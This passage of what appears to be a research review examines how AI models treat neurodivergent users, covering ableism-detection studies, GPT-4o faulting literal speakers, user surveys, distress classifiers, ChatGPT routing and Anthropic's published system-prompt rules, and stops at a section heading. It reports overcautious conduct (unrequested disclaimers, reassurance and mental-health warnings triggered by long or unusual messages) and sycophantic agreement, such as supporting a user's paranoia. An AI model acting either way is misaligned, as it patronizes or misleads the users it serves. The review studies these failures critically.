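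A follow-up paper, *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025), looked at what kinds of mistakes models make. It tested four small open models on 283 sentences on which two autistic graduate students agreed. The models seemed to react to individual words. They often flagged "aspie" and "autie" even when the writers were describing themselves, but missed sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness. Neither giving them 58 examples in which people had labelled such language anti-autistic nor telling a model to answer as someone very accepting of autistic people corrected this.

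Some of the models' explanations were confused. One writer compared talking with neurotypical people to playing chess "with a color I cannot see". Gemma 2 identified this as figurative language, while DeepSeek's model generated the objection that it "normalizes autism by comparing it to invisibility". DeepSeek's model also labeled a question about practising magick while autistic harmless on one run and ableist on the next. The researchers had asked for explanations of under five words, which left little room for context and may make the models look cruder than they were.

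An assistant that makes these mistakes might treat "aspie" as an insult and correct a user for describing herself that way, or treat "deficit" as neutral and use the word about her. Neither study tested for these effects, and the models tested were far smaller than those behind the leading assistants, which may be better at using context.

### Explaining ableism to disabled people

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, compared models' judgments with those of disabled people. They collected 200 comments, mostly from social media, of which 175 were ableist. They asked 130 disabled people to rate samples of the comments for toxicity and ableism on a ten-point scale. Three toxicity classifiers and four language models rated all 200.

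Disabled participants rated the toxicity of the ableist comments at 7.1 on average, while the classifiers rated it at 2.5. This gap is somewhat misleading, because scores from such classifiers often express how likely a comment is to be toxic, not how toxic it is. The language models' toxicity ratings are easier to compare with the participants' ratings, and GPT-4, Claude and Gemini also rated toxicity significantly lower than disabled people did. However, GPT-4, Claude and Llama rated ableism higher than disabled people did, especially in harmless comments. The participants had read definitions of toxicity and ableism and the models had not, which may explain part of the difference.

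Another 40 disabled people assessed the models' explanations. They liked that the explanations were short and identified common forms of ableism, but found them generic, clinical and judgmental. This is closer to what a patronized user experiences, since they were reacting to a model's tone. However, the models were explaining someone else's comment rather than answering the participants' own questions.

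A later study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), found a more favourable reaction. Just over 100 disabled people read two sets of notes on a short story about someone with a disability like theirs. GPT-4o wrote one set, and the other combined notes by disabled people. Participants agreed with both at about the same rate, roughly 72 percent, but 44 percent preferred GPT-4o's notes overall, 23 percent preferred the human ones, and the rest had no preference.

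The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Smith and colleagues chose their prompts after earlier ones produced inconsistent and overly critical notes, so they tested something closer to GPT-4o's best work. The "human" notes were a composite that GPT-4o drafted and the researchers edited against the original comments. This process may have removed much of what people like in human writing. Participants believed both sets came from an AI. They preferred GPT-4o's notes mainly for their consistency and accessible style, although they valued the emotional depth of the human notes.

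Agreement was lower for the story about an autistic software engineer, particularly on which phrases were ableist. In one edit, GPT-4o changed her "exceptional focus and pattern-recognition skills" to "keen focus and problem-solving skills". This removes a stereotype, but it could also remove something an autistic engineer would happily say about herself. Only about 15 people read each story, so the lower agreement is a fairly weak result.

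### Judging direct and literal speakers

*Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) is more informative about style than other studies of this kind because its main condition doesn't mention a diagnosis. It used 300 two-line dialogues in which the second speaker was direct or literal. In one, someone remarks that a man's words cut like a knife, and the other asks, "Is anyone bleeding?" GPT-4o drafted the dialogues, and three autistic people revised them.

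The researchers then asked GPT-4o to act as a "communication expert" and say whether the first speaker, the second, both or neither needed to improve. They repeated the question after adding a statement that one speaker was autistic, an instruction to take a "neurodiversity-informed stance", or both. The table shows how many times, out of 100 dialogues of each type, GPT-4o said that only the direct or literal speaker needed to improve.

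| Added to the prompt | Implied request taken literally | Figure of speech taken literally | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| One speaker is autistic | 46% | 44% | 70% |
| Neurodiversity-informed stance | 37% | 9% | 60% |
| Both additions | 12% | 1% | 53% |

Criticism of the second speaker is sometimes fair. In one dialogue, the second speaker tells a friend who wants to take up photography that their painting phase didn't last and that they shouldn't get their hopes up. Many people, including many autistic people, would find that unkind. The question put to GPT-4o also invited criticism, and the researchers did not ask people to judge the same dialogues, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o was harsher than a typical reader.

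The stronger evidence of bias is that GPT-4o faulted the first speaker at most 2 percent of the time in any condition. On the double empathy view, the first speaker could equally have asked plainly instead of hinting. GPT-4o instead treated hints and figures of speech as normal and the literal reading as a "failure of comprehension". Sometimes it assumed that the literal speaker was joking or being deliberately dismissive.

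Mentioning autism made GPT-4o more lenient about literal replies but barely changed how it judged blunt ones. In some answers, it treated the first speaker as the autistic one and faulted the second for not being clear enough for that person. The instruction about neurodiversity had a larger effect, though this may partly reflect GPT-4o's tendency to follow instructions. An autistic user who doesn't want to disclose their autism could still benefit from such an instruction, because it reveals nothing about them.

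In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 scenes of couples arguing, choose one partner in each to be autistic, and rewrite the scene to fit. GPT-4o tended to make the autistic partner rigid, apologetic and poor at expressing emotion, and in one scene it blamed a broken laptop on that partner's overwhelming feelings. The prompt asked how autism would change the conversation, which practically required GPT-4o to generalize about autistic people, but the generalizations it chose were unflattering.

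The dialogue results are nearly direct evidence of how an assistant would respond to a user who pastes in an argument with a colleague and asks who was at fault. They apply less well to a user who asks a literal question, because the assistant then has to answer the question rather than judge the person. GPT-4o could find the organ enthusiast's reading of "exact" too literal and still explain the gear ratios correctly.

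### Prompts based on disabled people's experience

DisaBench comes closer to testing how models treat users. Kim and colleagues at Microsoft held workshops with over 100 disabled people, then wrote 175 prompts with disability experts. Many of the prompts are phrased as a disabled person might ask them. Some are ordinary questions, and others were meant to provoke a harmful answer. The categories of harm include pity, encouragement to mask and worse answers after a user discloses a disability. Four annotators with experience of disability, including neurodivergence, labelled the answers from Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, and a fifth person settled disagreements.

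The annotators judged 24 percent of all answers harmful. The rate was 17.5 percent for prompts about neurodivergence and learning and 37 percent for prompts about vision. For ordinary questions, it was about 14 percent. These rates depend heavily on which prompts the team chose, so they don't estimate how often users encounter harm. The three models are also well behind the leading models of late 2026.

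For comparison, the team ran two automated classifiers, which flagged only 1 and 2 percent of the answers that people had judged harmful. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 27 percent of answers overall and on about a third of answers in the identity category, which covers masking. Their agreement on pity was barely better than chance. The fifth annotator had no experience of disability and flagged fewer subtle harms, so the final rates may be too low.

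DisaBench has no neutral versions of its prompts, so it can't show whether a disabled user received a worse answer than someone else would have. A patronizing answer, such as the Black–Scholes answer that left out the equations, is often hard to recognize without a comparison.

Two of DisaBench's categories also conflict with other ideas of respectful treatment. One counts very long or inconsistently formatted answers as a harm to people who process information differently. Upadhyay and colleagues counted lost technical content as a harm, so shortening an answer could improve one score and worsen the other. The other category covers answers that amplify "neurodivergent patterns". This concern is reasonable in the examples Kim and colleagues discuss, which involve compulsions and agoraphobia. But an annotator who applied the category loosely could mark a full answer about gear ratios as harmful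 because it encourages the organ enthusiast's interest.

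## What neurodivergent users report

Most of the tests described so far used prompts that researchers wrote or chose. Users' reports come from their own conversations with assistants, so they can include problems that nobody thought to test. These reports are direct evidence of what neurodivergent people value and dislike in an assistant, but only weak evidence of how assistants respond to a user's style. This is because a post rarely makes clear whether its writer had disclosed a diagnosis, and the writer can't see how the assistant would have answered a neurotypical person.

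### What people use assistants for

Carik and colleagues searched 61 Reddit communities for mentions of AI between November 2022 and January 2024. They kept autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety, the four conditions with enough material. They read 1,653 of about 55,000 posts, comments and replies, sorted them by theme, and identified 20 uses in five areas. The table shows how often each area came up for three of the conditions.

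| Area of use | Autism | ADHD | Dyslexia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating with other people | 35% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 28% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| Work and productivity | 8% | 26% | 14% |
| Learning | 7% | 12% | 20% |
| Mental health support | 8% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Autistic users often wanted help with the tone of an email or with understanding why someone had behaved as they did. People with ADHD had ChatGPT break large tasks into steps and summarise long documents, while dyslexic users wanted help with spelling and grammar or had replies read aloud. The figures cover what people discuss in these forums, which may differ from how they mostly use AI, since few people would post about asking a routine factual question.

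Ma and colleagues collected posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr, up to September 2025, that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. A language model filtered out irrelevant posts, leaving 3,984, and a researcher picked out passages from these by people who said they were autistic. The published counts cover only 289 excerpts, 239 about benefits and 50 about risks. Of the excerpts about benefits, 86 were about translating between autistic and neurotypical ways of communicating, 58 about starting or organizing tasks, 50 about understanding one's own autism, and 45 about calming down.

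Neither study could verify anyone's diagnosis, and Ma and colleagues add that an AI may have written or edited some of the posts. The excess of benefits over risks doesn't show what share of users are satisfied, because someone who tried ChatGPT once and disliked it has little reason to keep posting about it.

### Patience, directness and freedom from judgement

Many users value assistants because they can be blunt or ask for the same thing repeatedly without annoying anyone. One autistic user said that ChatGPT "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly". Another, in the Reddit discussions, was relieved that it did not misunderstand direct questions. A programmer with ADHD liked being able to have a concept explained several times. These accounts are evidence that assistants do not generally respond badly to direct or persistent users, though they come from people who were pleased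 enough to post.

In the sample that Carik and colleagues analysed, about 8 percent of the autism entries described AI as a listener that doesn't judge. Complaints that its answers were too neurotypical made up about 1.3 percent.

People welcomed emotional support when they asked for it. Ma and colleagues quote a user who typed that they were autistic and overwhelmed at a public pool, and who was delighted that the reply helped. That user had said they were distressed and wanted help, whereas the organ enthusiast had said neither.

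Interview findings are similar but include more of the drawbacks. *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots* (Giri, Brady and Marathe, 2026) is based on interviews with 23 neurodivergent adults, mostly young Americans with ADHD or autism. Eight of them used AI in place of human contact, in some cases to avoid burdening friends. In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"* (Glazko, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a group of neurodivergent researchers documented their own heavy use of AI. They found that it gave them more control over how they met their needs, but they often used it to satisfy other people's expectations about speed and behaviour. As experts, they were probably better than most users at spotting bad answers.

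People may keep using an assistant they don't much like. For *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 20 disabled people, eight of them neurodivergent. Many participants were sceptical of AI but kept using it because they needed the help.

### Workplace advice from a chatbot and a person

The best evidence that some autistic people prefer a chatbot comes from a small experiment. Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, had 11 autistic workers ask two supposed chatbots about their difficulties at work. One ran on GPT-4, and the other was a graduate student posing as a chatbot so that participants would feel free to criticize. Each participant had two sessions of up to ten minutes with each of the two.

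Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 to the student. On average, they rated GPT-4 5.75 out of 7 for helpfulness and the student 4.2. For how well each understood them, the average ratings were 6.05 and 4.75. GPT-4's replies were initially faster and longer, so the researchers roughly matched speed and length for the last five participants, who still rated GPT-4 higher. But the student had only three years' work experience and was not a trained adviser, so the result doesn't show that autistic workers would prefer a chatbot to a good coach or a friend who knows them.

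Much of the appeal came from how the advice was presented rather than from the advice itself. Nine participants liked the numbered lists and clear layout, and four liked the polite, conversational tone. The student often asked for more detail before answering, whereas GPT-4 assumed the missing context and answered at once. Seven participants found the extra exchanges off-putting, while four worried that GPT-4's assumptions made its advice less applicable. An assistant can ask when it is unsure what a user wants, but some autistic users find such questions a burden.

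A counsellor who coaches neurodivergent job-seekers then read the transcripts. She called some of GPT-4's advice perfect, such as keeping a written record of a conflict with a supervisor. Other advice was worded as if for a neurotypical reader, such as telling people to be approachable without explaining what that involves. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* (2024) gives the example of a participant who wanted to make friends and was told to walk up to people and start talking. The counsellor also found GPT-4's advice too optimistic, because it prepared people to request an accommodation but not to handle a supervisor's refusal.

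The participants and the counsellor were partly judging different things. Participants rated how clear and welcoming the answers were, while the counsellor predicted what would happen if someone followed them. Nobody checked what happened afterwards, so the study doesn't show who was right. Jang and colleagues also point out that specialists like the counsellor tend to encourage some conformity at work, which some autistic people resent.

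Only two participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic. The other nine are a rare example of autistic people writing to a model in their own words without disclosing their autism. The counsellor's main criticism was that GPT-4 treated them as neurotypical, not that it treated them as unwell. This is slight evidence against the worry that autistic style alone provokes concern. It is slight because the study had no neurotypical participants for comparison, and because the system prompt kept GPT-4 to short, workplace-appropriate answers, which may have discouraged remarks about wellbeing.

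### The survey of GPT-4o users

Some of the angriest complaints about being misread come from users of GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced it as the default in August 2025, then temporarily restored it for paying users after a backlash. In early 2026, the company announced that developers would lose access that February. According to the paper, users described the model's successors as "cold" and "robotic". Many also objected to routing, ChatGPT's automatic switching of some conversations to a different model.

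*GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) analysed answers from 645 people in December 2025. Both researchers disclose that they belong to the campaign to keep GPT-4o and use the model as an accessibility aid. They recruited respondents through the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. They prepared the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware.

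Seventy-eight people answered the autism questions. Of these, 87 percent said GPT-4o let them communicate naturally without "translating", and 72 percent said it understood a literal or detailed style. Seventy-one percent expected to have to resume masking if they lost the model. Ninety percent called the model a "cognitive bridge" that helped them process information, but this figure is less reliable because the question offered two strongly positive answers and no mild one. Duchesne and Xu acknowledge that this may have inflated the result.

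The report does not give separate figures on routing for autistic respondents. Among all 421 current GPT-4o users surveyed, with or without a disability or health condition, 90 percent felt that routing dismissed their authentic communication and 86 percent felt monitored or censored. About 55 percent of those with a condition said they had lost necessary support at a critical moment, compared with 35 percent of the others. In a February 2026 follow-up about OpenAI's newer safety measures, 93 percent of the 110 respondents with conditions said the measures misrepresented helpful conversations as harmful, and 81 percent felt shamed or disempowered.

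These percentages can't be generalized to autistic users, or even to autistic users of GPT-4o. People who barely noticed the model's replacement had no reason to follow the hashtag, so a larger sample from the same places would have the same bias. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified the movement's posts and found that about a fifth concerned collective action or users' rights. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) attributes the protests to users' reliance on GPT-4o for work and emotional attachment to it. Even the comparison between people with and without conditions is doubtful, because some advertisements described the survey as being about "accessibility impacts", which would particularly attract disabled people with a grievance.

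The survey shows that some autistic people regard a change of model as the loss of an accommodation. When asked where routing had happened, 92 percent of current users cited sharing personal experiences or feelings. That suggests the topic, rather than the writing style, triggers routing, although someone who discusses their feelings in an unusual style couldn't easily tell which was responsible.

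### The specific complaints

Few studies count how often users make a particular complaint. The table gives the closest figures for the complaints most relevant to pathologizing and patronizing replies, and for two other complaints.

| Complaint | Closest count |
|---|---|
| The assistant misreads the user as distressed or at risk | 93% of 110 people in the follow-up by Duchesne and Xu said safety measures misrepresented helpful conversations as harmful |
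| It tells the user to mask | Not counted |
| Its advice is vague | Not counted |
| Its replies are too long | 3 of 11 participants in the study by Jang and colleagues |
| It offers unwanted reassurance | Not counted |
| Its answers are too neurotypical | 1.3% of autism entries and 1.7% of ADHD entries analysed by Carik and colleagues |
| Its replies have to be read as text | 8% of dyslexia entries in the same study |

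The figures for overly neurotypical answers represent only four to seven entries for each condition. They are shares of forum discussion, not of conversations with ChatGPT, so they don't measure how often assistants give such answers. Someone irritated by these answers every day could post about them once or not at all.

**Misreading and reassurance.** A personal blog post, *Chat feels like the most exhausting neurotypical conversation*, comes closest to the organ example. It suggests that an assistant might take a complex question as a sign that the user is overwhelmed, and reply with encouragement and a short summary that misses the point. The post describes this as something that might happen and doesn't record a particular conversation.

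In *Neurodivergent users*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, someone with ADHD complains that models reassure too much and move into emotional subjects before the user is ready. The same person felt treated as an "average user". If that is right, the models were reassuring this person as they would anyone, rather than reacting to signs of ADHD. One would expect this if preference training rewards reassurance in general.

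The topic itself seems to prompt some unrequested disclaimers. An autistic Reddit user who often used ChatGPT to look up words said that it sometimes responded with stock warnings about how to discuss autism and reminders that autistic people vary. The user found this limiting and frustrating. A neurotypical person asking the same thing might well have received the same disclaimers.

Ma and colleagues found a nearly opposite complaint. Of the 50 excerpts about risks, 18 concerned ChatGPT agreeing too readily, for example by supporting someone's paranoia or obsessive medical research. Overprotection was not among their three risk themes, though autistic users may still experience it. Making assistants more agreeable could therefore solve the problem of overprotection while making excessive agreement worse.

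**Masking.** Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4 recommended eye contact, smiling and joining large group discussions, though less often after a user disclosed autism. One person Wohn and colleagues interviewed noticed similar advice.

However, users often ask for help with masking. Twelve of the 23 people interviewed by Giri and colleagues described using AI to mask, usually by making their writing sound neurotypical. Ma and colleagues quote an autistic worker who used AI to turn an angry message about three ignored requests into a calm email telling a colleague to take the lead. Refusing to soften that email would also be patronizing. Users have more reason to object to such changes when they asked for something else, or when, as in 16 of the risk excerpts, they felt that ChatGPT had begun to replace their own voice.

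**Vagueness.** Specialists complain about vagueness more than users do. The counsellor doubted that autistic people could act on advice such as understanding the other person's perspective, but the participants generally found GPT-4's answers clear and actionable. They may have been right about most of the answers, or they may have missed gaps that would show only when they tried to follow the advice.

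Users disagree about length. Of the three participants who sometimes found GPT-4's replies overwhelming, two said they would still rather have the detail. The blogger wanted depth but expected a summary, and the forum user with ADHD also disliked summaries. Other people with ADHD, however, use ChatGPT to shorten long documents.

These reports can show which failures bother people enough to write about them, but not whether writing style caused those failures. To test that, a user would have to resend the same question several times in a more neurotypical style and compare the answers, which hardly anyone would do during a working day.

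### How users work around the problems

Neurodivergent users often adapt the assistant themselves. Prompts and prompting tips made up about 11 percent of the ADHD entries that Carik and colleagues analysed and 8 percent of the dyslexia entries, but only about 1 percent of the autism entries. One person with ADHD shared a prompt that makes ChatGPT act as a coach, asking for the day's tasks and then ranking them by deadline and difficulty, with the easiest first to build momentum.

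Other workarounds address more specific mismatches. An autistic user couldn't use a popular "life coach" prompt because it told ChatGPT to keep asking questions, which made the user's mind go blank, so the user posted a modified version. Someone else built a custom chatbot that rewrites an employer's instructions to make hidden meanings explicit. A dyslexic user shared a tool that let people speak to ChatGPT and hear its replies. People edited ChatGPT's drafts by hand when the text didn't sound like them.

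Users in general do some of the same things. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of sycophancy and found that about 8 percent concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce it. Other users ignored the flattering parts of a reply or switched to a competing model. Some wrote in a colder, more technical tone to discourage social niceties. If this works, a blunt or formal style may bring less unrequested warmth, but nobody in these discussions ran a controlled comparison.

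Switching models doesn't help someone who depends on how one particular model responds. Most respondents with conditions in the GPT-4o survey had tried to replace it, and about 95 percent of those who tried said no other model was adequate. They were recruited from a campaign to save GPT-4o, so that answer is to be expected, but their difficulty may still be real. A user who has spent months learning how to get useful answers from a model has to start again when the company withdraws it.

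Workarounds also take effort that neurotypical users may not need to make. In *It's Like Drinking from a Fire Hose* (2026), a study of how people with ADHD learn from videos, five participants used AI to turn the material into summaries or notes. Nine had reservations about using it, partly because they would have to check its output, which is hard to do consistently with ADHD. Johnson and colleagues call such checking, along with paying subscription fees and disclosing personal data, an "accessibility tax".

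Frustration with prompting was the most common difficulty in the ADHD entries, accounting for about half of them. A person who turns to ChatGPT because they can't organize their thoughts must first organize them well enough to explain what help they need. Ready-made prompts from other users reduce that work, but only for people who know where to find them.

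## Distress detection and written rules in deployed assistants

Companies add programs to their AI products that look for users in crisis, along with written rules for responding to them. These safeguards could lead an assistant to express unrequested concern where the model alone would have just answered the question. The published rules show what companies intend, but the effects on neurodivergent users mostly must be inferred, because the companies' published results don't report on those users separately.

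### How products look for distress

Anthropic runs a classifier, separate from its assistant Claude, that scans conversations on its website for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner offers helplines and a chat with a trained professional. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, so a banner doesn't necessarily mean the user seems at risk.

In the other method, companies train the model that writes the replies to recognise distress, and may add instructions to its system prompt. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides to the signs of psychosis, mania, isolated delusions, suicidal thoughts and unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, along with the replies the company wants in each case. The user sees a reply that turns from the question to their state of mind, as in the organ example,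 without a banner.

ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. People absorbed in a favourite subject presumably see these reminders more often than most, but a reminder prompted by a long session involves fewer assumptions about a person than a remark about how much energy she is putting into a subject such as gear ratios.

### Why an unusual style could set off a false alarm

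Some signs of mania resemble ordinary neurodivergent behaviour. A person in a manic episode may talk fast and at length, jump between ideas and throw themselves into a project. A hurried message from someone with ADHD, or a long one about an autistic person's favourite subject, can look similar. Clinicians diagnose mania partly from a change in the person's usual behaviour, but an assistant that sees only a single conversation can't tell whether someone has always written this way or started recently.

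Literal language could also mislead a detector. For example, a user might ask whether people who mention "the voice in my head" actually hear it, and add that he hears his own quite clearly. He is asking about ordinary inner speech, but a model looking for signs of hallucinations might misclassify it as one.

Some written rules also depend on reading the parts of a message together. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who has lost his job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply expresses concern and offers crisis support. This is sensible because the combination is alarming, but it depends on reading neighbouring sentences as connected. People who often change subject mid-message will produce such combinations by accident more often.

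Claude has a similar rule. If someone mentions distress or a difficult experience and then asks for information that could be used for self-harm, such as details about bridges or tall buildings, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude to withhold the information and address the distress. Read strictly, the rule covers a bridge enthusiast who mentions a bad week at work and then asks how high a particular bridge is.

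No published test shows how often any of this happens to neurodivergent users, but the nearest evidence includes both false alarms and missed cases. The depression classifier described earlier detected symptoms in sports banter, while the open models that Wang and colleagues tested often missed real vulnerability. Writing style could also hide a crisis, since someone who reports three sleepless nights in one flat, exact sentence may seem calmer than they are.

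### Routing in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch models mid-conversation. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation given by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might send the message to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. It decided separately for each message, so the next one could go back to the user's chosen model. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

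According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 3 October made GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, as good as the reasoning model at handling distress. The router then began sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead when users had selected automatic switching or a model without reasoning.

Turley's wording suggests that the topic alone triggers routing, and most respondents to the GPT-4o survey believed this. If so, writing style shouldn't matter. But the release notes also mention "signs of acute distress", and recognising those means judging how a person seems. Neither Turley nor the release notes explain how much the system relies on wording rather than subject.

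Switching models by mistake is a small error if the new model answers the question equally well. It matters more to someone who depends on a predictable tone, because the tone can change twice in three messages for no visible reason. OpenAI removed both GPT-4o and that generation of GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, so complaints about switching between those two models don't apply to the current product.

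### The October 2025 update

For the same update, OpenAI consulted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. They wrote ideal answers, analysed ChatGPT's replies and rated their safety. OpenAI reported that replies falling short of its standards became 65 to 80 percent less common.

| Area | Fall in substandard replies in actual use | Fall on hard cases compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Automated score on hard cases, before and after |
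|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The figures for actual use and the automated scores compare the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. OpenAI chose the hard cases because models tended to fail them, so the scores don't describe everyday conversations. The 65 percent fall also doesn't show how common bad replies were in the first place. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so the standard is uncertain for many replies.

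OpenAI wrote in a footnote that to catch enough real cases "we have to tolerate some false positives", but it did not report a false positive rate. Its tests covered conversations with signs of trouble, and it published no results for a comparable set of excited, obsessive or oddly worded messages from people who were fine.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the accompanying safety report, has the same gap. Its mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926, but this measures whether replies avoided content that OpenAI's policies disallow. A model that recommended a therapist to every enthusiastic user could score very well. These figures therefore don't rule out the possibility that the update made ChatGPT much safer for people in crisis but more intrusive for others.

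Anthropic's published tests give a partial measure of false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075 percent of harmless requests related to suicide, such as questions about prevention research. However, this test would count a full answer as a success even if it included an unnecessary helpline number. Anthropic also checked whether Claude offered help "without being overbearing" in longer test conversations. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of those scenarios, up from 56 percent for Opus 4.1, but the score doesn't separate overbearing replies from missed dangers. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt used on its website.

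### Missed crises and false alarms

One argument for detecting distress is that it could help users in crisis. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users (about 1,500 per million) have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent (about 700 per million) show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts.

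The lawsuit's claims are allegations, but the companies' own tests show that older models often handled such conversations badly. The August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in only 27 percent of hard cases involving severe symptoms. When Anthropic had models take over real conversations about mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36 percent of the time and Opus 4.5 91 percent. Ma and colleagues' example of ChatGPT supporting someone's paranoia suggests that neurodivergent users need this protection too.

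Detection is difficult because severe symptoms are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. In every million users, it would correctly flag 630 of the 700 affected people and wrongly flag about 9,990 others. Only about 6 percent of its flags would be correct, by the base-rate formula used earlier for autism classifiers. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06 percent.

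The 1 percent false-positive rate is an assumption, and OpenAI's system may do much better. If the 0.07 percent estimate counts everyone the system flagged, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.07 percent, even if every flag was wrong. At a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent, about 56 percent of flags would be correct. But the system that produced the estimate may not be the one that acts during conversations, and companies may make the live system more sensitive.

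A low overall false-positive rate could hide a problem for a particular group. If 3 percent of users are autistic and the detector wrongly flags 2 percent of them, compared with 1 percent of other users, the overall rate is 1.03 percent, and a company that tracked only that figure would probably never notice the disparity.

When a system checks every message for distress, false alarms accumulate. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per message, someone who sends 100 messages in a week has about a one in ten chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The errors wouldn't be independent for a person whose ordinary style resembles a warning sign, and the system would flag that person repeatedly.

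As with guesses about autism, the acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the assistant does after a flag. If only 6 percent of flags are correct, a detector misjudges about 16 people for each one it identifies correctly, but showing a banner with a phone number does those 16 little harm and might save the other person's life. An assistant needs better evidence before it refuses to continue or suggests to someone that she may be losing touch with reality.

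### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's website and apps. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, tells Claude to look out for people who are unknowingly experiencing "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality", to avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved, and to share its concerns openly. Claude can also suggest talking to a professional or a trusted person.

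Other lines in the prompt have the opposite effect. Claude should treat people with kindness and "without making negative assumptions about their judgment or abilities", and should assume that the user is a capable adult unless it suspects that it is talking to a minor. Reasonable disagreements with Claude "should not be considered detachment from reality". This last rule protects the organ enthusiast if she correctly insists that the service manual is wrong and Claude disagrees, since treating her persistence as a symptom would be most insulting when she is right.

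The rules are less clear about ambiguous messages, where Claude should try to make sure that the user is happy and "approaching things in a healthy way". It also stays alert for mental health problems that emerge as a conversation develops. Another organ enthusiast wouldn't find a long message about gear ratios ambiguous, but a model that did could take these rules as a reason to ask whether the user is taking breaks.

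The September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 has stronger protection against pathologizing. Anthropic tells the model to avoid claims about anyone's mental state, not to speculate about people's motives unless asked, and not to name a diagnosis the user hasn't disclosed, even conversationally. "This level of detail can be a sign of hyperfixation" would probably break these rules, but "Remember that breaks are important" would not, because it contains no label or explicit claim about the user's mental state.

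The wellbeing section of the Opus 5 prompt says only that Claude cannot diagnose anyone, and omits the broader rule against claims about mental states. This omission doesn't show that Anthropic abandoned the rule. The two prompts are for different models, and a company may use instructions to correct a fault that only one of them has. For example, when Claude Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in discussions of suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reported that changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with the problem while it worked on the training.

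Such rules can change quickly, and often without explanation. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the prompt with its predecessor and found that Anthropic had removed a passage telling Claude not to foster over-reliance on itself and never to ask people to keep talking to it. Breunig suggests that the passage may have made conversations end abruptly or, less charitably, reduced use of the product.

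The same revision relaxed a rule against lists, which may help the autistic users who told Jang and colleagues that they liked numbered steps. But Claude now gives a high-level summary when someone asks for an explanation, unless they specifically request depth. A user who writes four detailed paragraphs has arguably requested depth without saying so explicitly. Neither the Fable 5.1 prompt nor the wellbeing section for Opus 5 mentions autism, ADHD, dyslexia or neurodivergence.

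### The long-conversation reminder

Models can drift from their instructions as a conversation grows, so Anthropic may attach a "long conversation reminder" to the end of a user's message. According to the published prompts, the reminder helps Claude keep its instructions in mind, and Claude should follow it when relevant and otherwise carry on normally. The prompts don't include the reminder's wording.

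In 2025, users complained on forums that Claude had abruptly begun to question their mental health after long conversations about creative or technical work. They blamed the reminder, which they said repeated the instruction to look for mania and psychosis. This is plausible, because an instruction placed right after a user's message may seem to be about that message. But the reports have no comparison group, and longer conversations also contain more material that could reasonably cause concern.

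If the complaints are right, people who talk at length about one subject would encounter the problem most often, including many autistic people and people with ADHD, as well as novelists and programmers. This would happen even if Claude reacted to their style as it does to anyone else's.

The current prompts don't mention the complaints. The line about reasonable disagreements addresses part of the problem, although it is unclear whether Anthropic wrote it in response to the complaints. Another line tells Claude not to recount or audit the conversation when it raises a concern. This may spare users a list of their supposed symptoms, but it makes the concern harder to dispute because users don't learn which messages caused it.

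### Paternalism in the Model Spec and Claude's constitution

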